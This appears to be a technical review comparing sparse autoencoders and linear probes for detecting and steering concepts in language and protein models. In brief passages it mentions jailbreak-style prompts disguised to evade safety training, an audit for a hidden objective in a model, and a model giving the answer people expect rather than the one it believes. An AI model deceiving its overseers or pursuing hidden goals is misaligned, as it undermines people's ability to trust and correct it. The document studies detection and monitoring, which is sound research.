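SAE training starts from random weights, so a latent that matches a concept might not appear in a second run. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They paired the latents one to one and counted a pair as shared if its encoder vectors and its decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent were shared. In SAEs with about 33,000 latents on Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, 42 per cent were shared. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia with different seeds, about 35 per cent of an average SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight.

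Agreement depends heavily on the setup. It fell when the SAEs had more latents in total or more active at once, and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs. Shi and colleagues cite a study of GPT-2 in which 94 per cent of the latents in a small SAE, with only 3,072 latents, had a match in a second run. However, that study compared only decoder vectors and did not require one-to-one pairs.

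Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 to measure how often individual latents reappear across runs. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. About 52 per cent of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. An SAE with an L1 penalty and a similar number of active latents had almost no unstable latents, but it explained 83 per cent of the variance, compared with 89 per cent for the TopK SAEs. Training the TopK SAEs for longer reduced the share of unstable latents only to about 8 per cent.

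The unstable latents fired less than half as often as the stable ones, and their descriptions more often mentioned punctuation or word fragments. Switching off stable latents damaged the reconstruction much more than switching off four times as many unstable ones.

Together, the unstable latents occupied a region with fewer dimensions than the stable ones did. SAEs trained with other seeds found nearly the same region but divided it into different directions, so the unstable latents were not simply noise. The researchers reproduced this in a simulation where 20 of 100 features shared a two-dimensional plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 features reliably, but features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. This ambiguity in how to divide a region can explain unstable latents in GPT-2, though it may not be the only cause.

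A latent with a convincing description may not be stable across seeds. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, latents could still get high scores for their descriptions, but few of them reappeared across seeds. A researcher who has found a latent for her concept should repeat the search in an SAE trained with another seed, if one is available. If the concept reappears along a different direction, she can trust the latent as a detector more than she can trust its decoder vector.

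### The case for stable features

Peng and colleagues argue that these disagreements are compatible with a fixed set of true features, which they call atoms. Their central result, the recovery principle, is that an SAE too small to represent every atom will still find the most common ones, and that larger SAEs will add less common ones.

Suppose a dictionary has m latents, and list the atoms from most to least common. Atom i has frequency pi, and T(m) is the sum of the frequencies of all atoms after the m-th. The theorem guarantees that the dictionary recovers atom i if

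pi ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m. As m grows, less of the total frequency is left over, so more atoms meet the condition.

Intuitively, combining concepts into one latent is inefficient. If trees often stand next to pavements, a single latent for "tree and pavement" would save space, but representing a tree on its own would then require a second latent to cancel the pavement. Separate latents for "tree" and "pavement" handle all the cases with no more latents.

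The theorem makes strong assumptions. Every activation must be an exact sum of at most K atoms with non-negative values, and the directions must map different sparse codes to clearly different activations. For any two atoms, each must sometimes occur without the other, and the values must vary enough to cover the whole range of combinations. The SAE must use the correct K and reach an error within a constant factor of the best possible. The theorem also lets the code be any sparse function of the input, whereas a standard SAE must compute it in one pass.

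The guarantee is also weak. If the i-th most common atom has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only as the square root of m, so an SAE 16 times as large is guaranteed to recover about four times as many. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

A parent and child violate the assumption that each atom sometimes occurs without the other, so Peng and colleagues prove a separate result for families of one parent and two children. It guarantees latents that fire on the right inputs, but doesn't guarantee that their directions are right.

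The theorem seems to contradict the absorption argument because the two make different assumptions. In the numerical example, the parent and child always had the same strength. If the parent is weaker than the child, say 0.5 against 1, the activation is (0.5, 1). The child latent that has absorbed the parent would produce (1, 1), and the parent latent would need a value of −0.5 to correct it, but SAEs don't allow negative values. The theorem assumes that such cases occur. It also assumes that the SAE can use enough active latents to represent every feature present, so absorption has little benefit. Whether real features vary in strength like this is an empirical question, and spelling features may not, since a word either starts with S or doesn't.

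### Testing the theory

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two text-embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They trained TopK SAEs on embeddings of 90 million texts, repeatedly doubling the width from 512 to 131,072 latents and increasing the number of active latents from 32 to 128.

If SAEs find common atoms first, latents in small SAEs should persist in larger ones. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73 per cent of decoder vectors for the Gemini model and 69 per cent for the Nemotron model had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each of the five larger SAEs. Comparing firing patterns instead of directions gave 60 and 66 per cent. This supports the theory for common features but gives little evidence about rare ones, because the roughly 3,000 persistent latents are only about 2 per cent of the largest dictionary.

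SAEs trained on different data should also share the atoms that are common in both datasets. Pairs of SAEs with 16,384 latents shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their decoder vectors. Principal components, the directions of greatest variance, usually had almost no matches, and at most 15 per cent of them matched, so similar data alone doesn't explain the agreement between SAEs.

The prediction most relevant to absorption is that large SAEs should recover both parents and children. The researchers searched for latents matching word prefixes, places and biological species at several levels of generality. At every level, average F1 was highest in one of the two largest SAEs.

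Some parent features disappeared at intermediate SAE widths and returned at larger ones. For the Gemini model, one latent in the smallest SAE fired on nearly all words starting with "a". In the SAE with 2,048 latents, the best "a" latent fired on only 24 per cent of words starting with "ab" and 34 per cent of those starting with "ap", while separate latents detected these prefixes. In the largest SAE, an "a" latent fired on 95 per cent of the "ab" words and 93 per cent of the "ap" words, although the separate latents for those prefixes were still present.

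The larger SAEs also had more active latents, and this, rather than their width, may be why the parent latent returned. When the researchers gave the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest, the dip disappeared. This fits the finding that too few active latents cause mixing, and it suggests that a less sparse SAE is worth trying, as well as a wider one, when a parent latent is missing. But the first-letter study found more absorption in wider SAEs, so width alone may not help.

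### From embedding models to chat models

An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, which other programs use to search for or compare texts. In a chat model, each token's activation helps later layers choose the next word, so it must also carry information such as spelling, position and partial results. Some of this information may be active on most tokens or take a form that isn't a sparse sum of directions. Peng and colleagues mention residual streams as a natural next test.

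The studies of seeds and absorption are more direct evidence for inner layers, but the first-letter study used the base version of Gemma-2-2B, and most of the seed results come from small models. Until someone repeats the tests of the atomic theory on the residual stream of a chat model, with several seeds and numbers of active latents, a researcher can't assume that a larger SAE will restore a missing parent feature there. She can check this for her own concept by repeating the search across the widths and sparsity levels available for her model.

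## Choosing a method for a concept that is already known

A researcher with labelled examples of a concept can use them to train a probe or to search an SAE for matching latents. Since both methods use the same labels, the choice depends on which detects the concept better, especially on inputs that differ from the labelled ones. Probes have worked better in most direct comparisons on language models, and simulations with known features help explain why.

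### Combinations missing from the training data

The triangle of three features in a plane shows how badly a probe that is perfect on its training data can do on a new combination. Let each active feature have a value spread evenly between 0 and 1. The task is to tell whether feature 1 exceeds 0.5. The training data contain features 1 and 2 together and features 2 and 3 together, but never features 1 and 3. The probe vector (1, 0.577) is perpendicular to a2, so it gives

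reading = z1 − z3

In the training data, z3 is always 0 when feature 1 is present, so a threshold of 0.5 classifies every input correctly. When features 1 and 3 occur together, the probe's reading passes the threshold only if feature 1 exceeds feature 3 by more than 0.5. The probe then misses three quarters of the cases it should detect but raises no false alarms, so its accuracy is 62.5 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Barin-Pacela and colleagues derived a formula for this kind of failure at other angles and confirmed it in simulations.

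They then ran larger simulations with 50 to 10,000 features, usually with ten active at a time. The activations had fewer dimensions than there were features, such as 47 dimensions for 100 features. When feature 1 was active, the other nine active features came from the first half of the list in the training data and from the second half in the test data. The task was again to tell whether feature 1 exceeded 0.5, and the researchers trained the same kind of logistic classifier on every method's output.

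The linear probe classified the activations themselves, while other classifiers used the latents of several SAE designs. Another used classical dictionary learning, which alternates between finding a sparse code for each input with FISTA, the iterative solver described earlier, and adjusting the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error. As an upper limit, the researchers also gave FISTA the true representation vectors, a setup they called the oracle.

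The oracle stayed about 97 per cent accurate on the new combinations at every size. With up to 500 features, dictionary learning reached about 92 per cent, compared with the linear probe's 83 per cent. With more features, it was less accurate than the probe. SAE latents had no consistent advantage over the raw activations at any size.

The researchers also measured how well each method recovered all the features. They paired each latent with a feature and averaged the correlations between the paired values, so a perfect method would score 1. At 10,000 features, dictionary learning scored about 0.3. Linear readings trained on the true values of every feature scored only 0.07. The reading for feature 1 still had an AUROC of about 0.93 on the new combinations, so detecting a feature was again much easier than recovering its value.

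More training data helped dictionary learning but not SAEs. With 100 features, the recovery score for dictionary learning rose from about 0.5 with 100 training inputs to 0.98 with 1,000. ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off between 0.35 and 0.45 even with 100,000 inputs, and JumpReLU SAEs fell below 0.1.

### Testing the encoder and the dictionary separately

An SAE can fail because its encoder computes the wrong code or because its dictionary contains the wrong directions. To separate these causes, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each trained SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA, which they started once from all zeros and once from the encoder's code. If the encoder were the main problem, FISTA should have recovered the features much better than the encoder did.

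Both versions of FISTA scored about the same as the SAE encoders on recovery, roughly 0.15 to 0.4, while dictionary learning, which found its own directions, scored between 0.75 and 0.95. The researchers concluded that the low scores came from the dictionary. They also found that with 5,000 features, the average cosine similarity between the decoder vectors and the true representation vectors was only about 0.2 to 0.35, for dictionary learning as well as for SAEs, which supported this conclusion. Correcting the lengths of the decoder vectors didn't help, because the error was in their directions.

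With such a dictionary, most of the latents that fire are the wrong ones. In the simulation with 5,000 features and ten active, a ReLU SAE activated about 120 latents per input, and about one of them was right. A TopK SAE activated ten, the correct number, but only 3 per cent of those were right.

The TopK SAE with 100 features was an exception. Its decoder vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true vectors, and FISTA scored 0.87 with its dictionary, about twice the score of TopK encoders in the experiment on training data. The encoder seems to have been the larger problem in this case. Dictionary learning that started from this dictionary reached 0.94 within five rounds of updates, compared with about 50 from a random start.

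A more powerful encoder does not necessarily solve the problem either. In a simulation with three features, an SAE with a hidden layer added to its encoder recovered the feature values almost perfectly for the combinations in its training data. But it assigned every input with the combination missing from that data to one it had been trained on.

Several figures differ between parts of the paper:

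- Barin-Pacela and colleagues put the size up to which dictionary learning beats probes at 500 features in the results and 1,000 in the conclusion.
- They give the oracle's lowest recovery score as 0.95 in one place and 0.83 in another. The first figure is for familiar combinations and the second for new ones.
- For 100 features, they report a probe accuracy of 68 per cent in the experiment on training data, but about 83 per cent in the experiment on the number of features.
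- They write in the main text that replacing the encoder does not help, but in an appendix that it consistently improves on the SAE. With 5,000 features, the best sparsity penalty raised one SAE's score from 0.25 to 0.4, while the oracle scored about 0.95, so the replacement helped somewhat but left most of the gap.
- They write that the TopK SAE's accurate directions disappeared in larger simulations, but a figure caption gives a cosine similarity above 0.9 at every size.

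The last difference matters most because it affects whether the dictionary is also the weak part of large TopK SAEs. The other differences don't change how the methods rank.

### The same comparison on language models

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues could compare only how well each method predicted human labels. They used eight text-classification datasets, including the professions in short biographies, the ratings of product reviews and the languages of parliamentary speeches. For each method, they trained a logistic classifier on all its latents, except for the linear probe, which they trained on the raw activations. The table gives the average test accuracy in per cent.

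| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Pythia-70M |
|---|---|---|
| Classical dictionary learning | 95.8 | 92.4 |
| Linear probe | 95.6 | 92.2 |
| SAE | 94.6 | 92.2 |

On Gemma, dictionary learning beat the TopK SAE on all eight datasets and the probe on six, but its average lead over the probe was less than 0.2 percentage points. The caption on the table of Pythia results refers to Gemma, but the surrounding text and the different scores indicate that the results are for Pythia.

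These tests don't withhold any combinations of concepts, so they can't show whether dictionary learning would keep the larger advantage it had in the simulations. For ordinary classification, a gain of 0.2 points hardly justifies training a dictionary and solving an optimisation problem for every input. In these results, a classifier using all of an SAE's latents can come close to a probe, but researchers usually want only a few latents because they can inspect those individually.

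### 113 datasets and four difficult conditions

SAEs might be more useful when labels are scarce or unreliable, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful latents is less likely to fit accidental patterns than one with thousands of weights.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. The tasks included recognising front-page headlines, ungrammatical sentences and text written by ChatGPT. The main experiments used the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. To build each SAE probe, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes, then trained a logistic classifier on them.

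One study tested whether SAE probes were worth adding to a toolkit of five ordinary methods: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, decision trees and small neural networks. It compared this toolkit with a second one that contained the same methods plus SAE probes. For each dataset, the study selected the method in each toolkit with the highest AUROC on validation data, then measured that method's AUROC on separate test data so that a lucky validation score would not inflate the result.

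With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the rule selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets. The average test score fell slightly when SAE probes were available, so their better validation scores did not, on average, carry over to the test data. The researchers then made the task harder in four ways.

| Condition | Change to the data | Comparison | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
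| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Toolkits with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain from SAEs |
| Unequal classes | 5 to 95 per cent positive examples | Toolkits with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain from SAEs |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | Logistic regression and one SAE probe | No meaningful gain from SAEs |
| Shifted inputs | Eight datasets with altered test examples | Logistic regression and one SAE probe | SAE probe often worse |

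The toolkit rule needs validation data that resemble the test data, so the researchers did not use it when labels were wrong or inputs were shifted. Two of the eight shifted datasets were harder versions of standard tests of grammar and logical inference. Three had test texts in another language. In the other three, the researchers changed the form of names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters.

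One of the translated tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC on French texts was only 0.64. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent fired most strongly on the English version and not at all on the French one. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate this limit.

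They also considered whether irrelevant latents caused the SAE probes to fail. They asked a language model to rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were to the task. On the living-room task and one of the inference tasks, keeping only the top-ranked latent improved the AUROC on shifted data by 0.02 and 0.05. These gains were small compared with the drop caused by the shift, so the main problem was that the relevant latents did not work on the new inputs.

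An earlier Anthropic experiment found a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting biological misuse. It used each latent's highest value across all tokens instead of its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 datasets, SAE probes won on 20 per cent of them, up from 2 per cent. But the ordinary probes in that comparison still used only the last token. When ordinary probes used a learned weighted average over all tokens, the SAE probes' share fell to 9 per cent, so much of their apparent advantage had come from access to more of the text.

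The study leaves open whether better SAEs would help. The researchers compared eight designs published between 2023 and 2024 and found a slight improvement over time, but it was too small to distinguish from chance. They also note that even a dictionary of the model's true features might offer only a small advantage over an ordinary probe.

### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how to detect whether a user was asking a chat model for help with something harmful. They expected a probe on a few sparse-autoencoder latents to be less affected by accidental cues and so work better on unfamiliar requests.

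The detectors were trained on 4,046 prompts for the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. Some harmful requests were disguised to get past the model's safety training, and some harmless ones contained alarming text. The 3,850 shifted test prompts came from other datasets and used disguises absent from the training data, so a detector could not succeed just by recognising alarming words or a familiar disguise.

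The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the shifted data. A single SAE latent did not separate the training examples well. Probes using about 20 latents fitted the training data and worked on similar test prompts, but were clearly worse on the shifted ones. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe.

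Part of the gap came from information that the SAE discarded. Training a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations reduced the AUROC by only about 0.002 on familiar prompts, but by 0.048 on shifted prompts, or 0.039 for an SAE with further training on chats. An SAE can seem to preserve a concept when tested on familiar data and still lose information that matters for new inputs.

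Smith and colleagues considered several explanations for the rest of the gap:

- "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few features, in which case even a perfect SAE would need many latents to match the label.
- The concept may be simple, but the SAE's latents may represent its parts inaccurately.
- Some of the necessary directions may be missing from the dictionary.
- Latents may represent accidental cues just as well as relevant concepts, so limiting a probe to a few latents would not favour the relevant ones.

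They suspected a mixture of these causes. Better training could fix inaccurate or missing latents, but it would not make a complicated label simple. The near-perfect linear probe does not show which causes apply, because it can add up small contributions from many features.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment did not really test the SAE's quality. He argued that even if an SAE broke every activation down completely into understandable concepts, a classifier restricted to a few of them might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. He thought a fairer test would be whether people could improve a classifier by reading the latents' descriptions and choosing which latents to exclude. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small gap between the SAE classifier and the ordinary probe would have been acceptable, but a large one suggested that the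 SAE had failed to find the right concepts.

Another commenter argued that a latent might accurately represent the model's own concept of harm, which could differ slightly from the one behind the labels. A probe trained on the labels would then predict the labels better, while the latent might predict the model's behaviour better. The labels matter for building a detector of harmful requests, but the model's own concept may matter more for studying why the model refuses a request.

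SAEs did help the team improve its data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best latents for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks. The researchers then noticed that only the harmless prompts contained questions, because the harmful ones were all instructions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. The correction also helped the linear probe, which would probably have learned the same cues.

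Ordinary probes can also reveal such cues. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent for punctuation that distinguished human from ChatGPT-written text with an AUROC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop. They later ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it also responded most strongly to punctuation. The SAE was more practical because its latents already had descriptions and examples to inspect, and because it separated the cue from other things a probe might combine with it.

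### When the information is spread over many latents

An SAE can retain a concept that no single latent detects well. An example comes from Boltz-1, a model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and stretches of the chain can form helices, flat strands or irregular coils. Programs can identify these forms from a structure and label every position in the chain.

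*Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1* (Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared linear probes with SAEs that had 2,048 latents, 256 of them active at each position. It studied both main parts of Boltz-1: the trunk, which processes the amino-acid sequence, and the diffusion module, which generates the atoms' coordinates. At the trunk's output, the probe's F1 was 0.85 for helices and 0.82 for strands, compared with 0.73 and 0.51 for the best single latent. But a probe on all the latents together recovered about 97 per cent of the ordinary probe's F1 in the trunk and about 82 per cent in the diffusion module.

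In the trunk, then, the SAE kept nearly all the linearly readable information about these forms but did not concentrate it in one latent. Splitting or absorption could explain this, or the human category may not match a single feature. The larger gap in the diffusion module suggests that the SAE there also lost some of the information or made it harder to read.

Incomplete labels can make any of these detectors look worse than it is. When Jedryszek and colleagues scored the trunk's helix probe against a database that records only some of the known helices, its F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.41. About 90 per cent of its apparent false alarms were real helices the database did not list. Anyone comparing a probe and a latent on partly labelled data should therefore check a sample of the false alarms before deciding that either has failed.

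### Steering towards a concept

Someone who wants to change a model's behaviour needs a direction that has the right effect when added to the activations, and the best detector may not provide one. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared detection and steering on the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers from automatically generated descriptions of SAE latents, and used another language model to write 144 training examples for each concept. The detection tests included difficult negative examples, in which a related word appeared in a different sense.

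To test steering, the researchers added a direction to the model's activations while it answered ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that ignored the instruction scored zero however often it mentioned the concept.

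| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
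| Logistic probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Most of the SAE's weakness in detection came from how the latent was chosen. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples instead of automatic descriptions to find the best latent, the AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, close to the logistic probe's 0.940. They acknowledge that the poor results partly reflect the descriptions, which often focus on particular words and miss broader concepts. The detection test was also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words had an AUROC of 0.914.

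However, choosing a better detector did not improve steering. The latents chosen with labels steered slightly worse than those chosen by description, and the logistic probe steered worse than either. The mean difference was among the best detectors and steered better than the SAE latents, but far worse than a prompt. A researcher who needs one direction for detection and steering would do better to train it for both, as in ReFT-r1.

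In the protein model Boltz-1, a direction can also detect a concept without controlling it. Jedryszek and colleagues found a probe direction that detected strands with an F1 of 0.78 in new proteins, but adding it at any of 13 layers did not noticeably increase the number of strands in the predicted structure. They suspect that Boltz-1 stores the pairing of strands in a different set of activations, which their edit could not reach. Directions for helices and coils had the expected effect, but the best single latent for coils did not.

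*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) later reported much better steering with SAE latents than AxBench had. On Gemma-2-9B, SAE latents had scored only 0.14 to 0.19 in AxBench, but in the later study, latents for topics from several online forums scored close to AxBench's LoRA results of about 0.6. Prompting was clearly better than SAE steering in both studies.

The two studies differed in several ways.

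| | Wu and colleagues | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Automatic descriptions of latents | Tags that users gave to posts on Stack Exchange forums |
| Latents | The described latent, or the best match in 144 examples | The 50 best matches per forum, after filtering |
| Layers of Gemma-2-9B | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |
| Steering | Adding the decoder vector | Fixing the latent at a chosen value |
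| Tuning | 14 strengths, ten instructions | 20 strengths, 20 instructions |

Jørgensen and Hansen matched latents with tags by counting how often each latent fired in each post and comparing the counts with the post's tags. They kept only tags with at least 50 posts and removed latents that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output. One successful latent represented alcohol. When they steered the model with it and asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model answered correctly and then added a warning about excessive drinking.

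The selection and labelling of latents probably explain most of the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random latents using the latents' automatic descriptions and got scores largely consistent with the low ones in AxBench. Latents selected by their method also steered better than random ones when both kept their automatic descriptions. Removing the filter for likely effects on the output made only a modest difference, as did using SAEs with more active latents. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that AxBench was also at a disadvantage because it used a single steering strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues report choosing the strength separately for each concept.

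The new result shows that some SAE latents steer well, but the method keeps only the tags that happen to have well-matched latents, so the result doesn't show that SAEs beat supervised methods for a concept chosen in advance. Jørgensen and Hansen also took the LoRA scores from AxBench instead of training LoRA on their own concepts, which are often simpler. Prompting scored higher on these concepts than in AxBench, so LoRA and the mean difference might have improved too. They also could not steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct well with the same approach.

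A researcher who only wants the model to mention a topic or adopt a style should try a prompt first. Steering is more useful for testing what a direction does inside the model. Jørgensen and Hansen describe it as "controlled damage" that is less useful in production.

### Known concepts and unknown ones

For a known concept with good labels, a probe is the better detector in the comparisons. Logistic regression is a sensible default, and a version that learns how much weight to give each token is worth trying if the evidence is spread over a long text. The researcher can then use an SAE to check her data by finding the latents whose activations differ most between the positive and negative examples. The SAE can come from a different model, as Smith and colleagues point out, because the purpose is to find patterns in the texts.

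A probe can't help when nobody has thought of the concept, because there are no labels to train it on. Kenny Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs should be used to discover unknown concepts rather than to act on known ones. Jedryszek and colleagues reached a similar view of protein models. In a companion study, their group found latents for functional parts of proteins, including a pattern in a family of enzymes, that the database used for labels did not list. They warn that such discoveries need independent confirmation.

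Discovery is also harder to evaluate than detection. A latent that suggests a useful hypothesis may be valuable even if it misses many examples, since the researcher can then collect labels and train a probe. But other methods can suggest hypotheses too. Marks mentions an exercise in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a language model, and searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs.

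Some concepts fall between these cases because people can name them but can't isolate them in labelled data. Marks gives the example of a classifier that predicts profession from biographies but relies on gender, where everyone in the available data for one profession is a man and everyone for the other is a woman. A probe trained on this data can't separate gender from profession. With an SAE, a person can read descriptions of the latents the classifier uses and remove the ones related to gender. Marks and colleagues did this successfully, although deleting gendered words from the biographies later proved effective too.

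People disagree about how often this situation will arise. In the same discussion, one commenter doubted it would be common in practice, because a team willing to invest in interpretability could also invest in collecting better examples. Marks expects it to matter for concepts that are hard to separate by any choice of data. One example is the difference between a model giving the answer it believes and the answer it expects a person to believe. If people judge the answers, the two agree whenever the people are right, and when the people are wrong, their labels favour the answer the model expects them to believe.

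Monitoring a deployed model for harmful requests usually involves a known concept. The detector must also use little compute, because it may run on every conversation. A linear probe adds only one inner product per activation it reads to the model's existing computation. Smith and colleagues expected such probes to have many practical uses in monitoring advanced models. After these results, their team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority but kept SAEs for investigating unexplained failures.

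## Testing whether a finding carries over

When a probe and an SAE latent seem to represent the same concept, researchers may want to apply findings about one to the other. For example, a researcher with a probe for deception may want to monitor the matching latent instead. Another, who has steered a model with a latent, may want to say that the labelled concept caused the change. Saying that a finding carries over can mean five different things, and each needs its own test.

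| Claim | Test | What counts as passing |
|---|---|---|
| The same information is present | Train a probe on all the latents together and test it on new examples | It scores almost as well as a probe on the activations, and clearly better than one on a random SAE |
| The two respond to the same inputs | Compare their outputs example by example | They flag nearly the same examples, and the exceptions have no pattern |
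| They point the same way | Take the cosine between vectors that do the same job | It is far above the best cosine that a control probe achieves, and has the right sign |
| Changing them has the same effect | Edit the activation with each and compare the model's outputs | The intended output changes by a similar amount, with few side effects |
| They hold up on new kinds of input | Repeat the tests on inputs that break the old correlations | Neither does much worse than the other |

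How close a match must be depends on its use, and passing one test in the table does not guarantee passing the next. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) recommends testing a latent separately for monitoring, where it has to respond when the concept is present, and for steering, where it has to change the output. Bal also recommends repeating the tests whenever someone retrains the SAE.

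### The same information

A researcher who starts from a probe can run her labelled examples through the SAE's encoder and train a second probe on all the latents. If the concept has graded values, she can score the result with R², the share of the variation in those values that a linear formula predicts from the latents. She needs to compare the result with one from a random SAE, because thousands of random latents also preserve much of the activation.

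If a researcher starts from a latent, its description is only a guess about the concept. To test this guess, she can ask people to label new examples without seeing the latent's values, then train a probe on the original activations with those labels. If the probe fails, the layer may not represent the concept linearly, and the latent may be responding to something else that fits the description.

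A linear formula can predict a concept perfectly from the latents (R² = 1) even when no single latent matches the concept. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) prove this with a construction in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*. Suppose there are 100 independent concepts, each present in half of the inputs, and 100 latents, one for each concept. Each latent outputs the number of concepts present, plus 0.01 if its own concept is among them. A linear formula can recover every concept exactly from these outputs, but no latent has a correlation above about 0.1 with any concept.

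### The same responses

Two detectors can have the same AUROC but make mistakes on different examples. The test for matching responses therefore compares them on each example, either by correlating their values or by counting how many examples both flag.

To estimate a latent's false alarms and misses, people also need to label texts on which it fires weakly or not at all.

The result also depends on the data. The probe (1, 0.693) from the triangle of three features was meant to detect feature 1 but was trained on unbalanced examples. On its training data, its reading correlates with the true value of feature 1 at 0.89. If the three features instead occur independently and equally often, this correlation falls to 0.67, and the reading correlates with feature 3 at −0.74. The probe then tracks the absence of feature 3 more closely than the presence of feature 1.

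Matching responses don't imply matching directions either. In the earlier example of "cat" and "happy", the probe vectors (1, 0) and (1, −0.75) point in clearly different directions, but they give identical readings unless the data includes at least one happy text.

### Which vectors to compare

An SAE has an encoder vector and a decoder vector for each latent, and comparing either with a concept vector is only meaningful if the two have the same function. The encoder vector is comparable to a vector used to detect a concept, and the decoder vector to one that describes what the concept adds to the activations.

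| Vector from labelled data | Its job | SAE vector to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a logistic or least-squares probe | Reads the concept | Encoder vector |
| Difference between the group means | Estimates what the concept adds | Decoder vector |
| Probe weights multiplied by the covariance matrix | Estimates what the concept adds | Decoder vector |
| Vector trained for steering | Changes the activation | Decoder vector |

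Probe weights match encoder vectors only approximately, because a latent's value also depends on its threshold and, in a TopK SAE, on which other latents have high pre-activations. The difference in mean activations between examples with and without a concept is comparable to a decoder vector only if the two groups are otherwise balanced.

A search through many latents will also find a fairly high cosine by chance. If all the vectors pointed in random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the best of 100,000 latents would have a cosine of about 0.07 with a given probe. If the vectors all lay within the same 100 dimensions, the best cosine would be about 0.4. Most of the variation in activations can fall within about that many dimensions, so a researcher can't assume that 0.4 is a good match. Training several probes on shuffled labels and recording each one's best cosine with the same dictionary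 gives a more reliable baseline.

### Concept cones

Rocchi and colleagues developed several measures for comparing an entire set of labelled concepts with a dictionary. The concepts came from concept bottleneck models, image classifiers that first predict human-labelled properties, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then choose a class using only those predictions. Each property has a weight vector that works like a linear probe.

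A dictionary's concept cone is the set of all vectors made by adding its vectors in non-negative amounts. SAE reconstructions lie in such a cone, apart from a constant offset, because latent values cannot be negative. Rocchi and colleagues argue that the cone of a good SAE dictionary should contain most human concepts, preferably as combinations of only a few latents, while leaving room for concepts nobody has labelled.

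Coverage measures how much of the concept vectors the cone can reproduce. The method approximates each concept vector as a weighted sum of the SAE's M decoder vectors, with non-negative weights α1, …, αM. It finds the weights by solving the same kind of penalised problem that ISTA solves for activations, whose penalty favours using few latents. Coverage is the total squared length of these approximations divided by the total squared length of the concept vectors, so it is 1 if the cone reproduces every concept vector.

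The other main measures are:

- Geometric alignment takes each latent's decoder vector, finds its highest absolute correlation with any concept vector, and averages this over the latents.
- Activation alignment does the same with the latent's values on a set of images and the concept predictions on those images.
- R² measures how well a linear formula predicts all the concept predictions from all the latent values.

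In practice, the researchers averaged the 20 best matches for each latent instead of using only the best one.

As a check, they compared a trained TopK SAE with a randomly initialised one. Both had 4,096 latents and used activations from the image network ResNet-50 on the CUB set of bird photographs. The reference model had 168 labelled bird attributes.

| Measure | Trained SAE | Random SAE |
|---|---|---|
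| Coverage | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| R² | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Mean of geometric and activation alignment | 0.083 | 0.060 |

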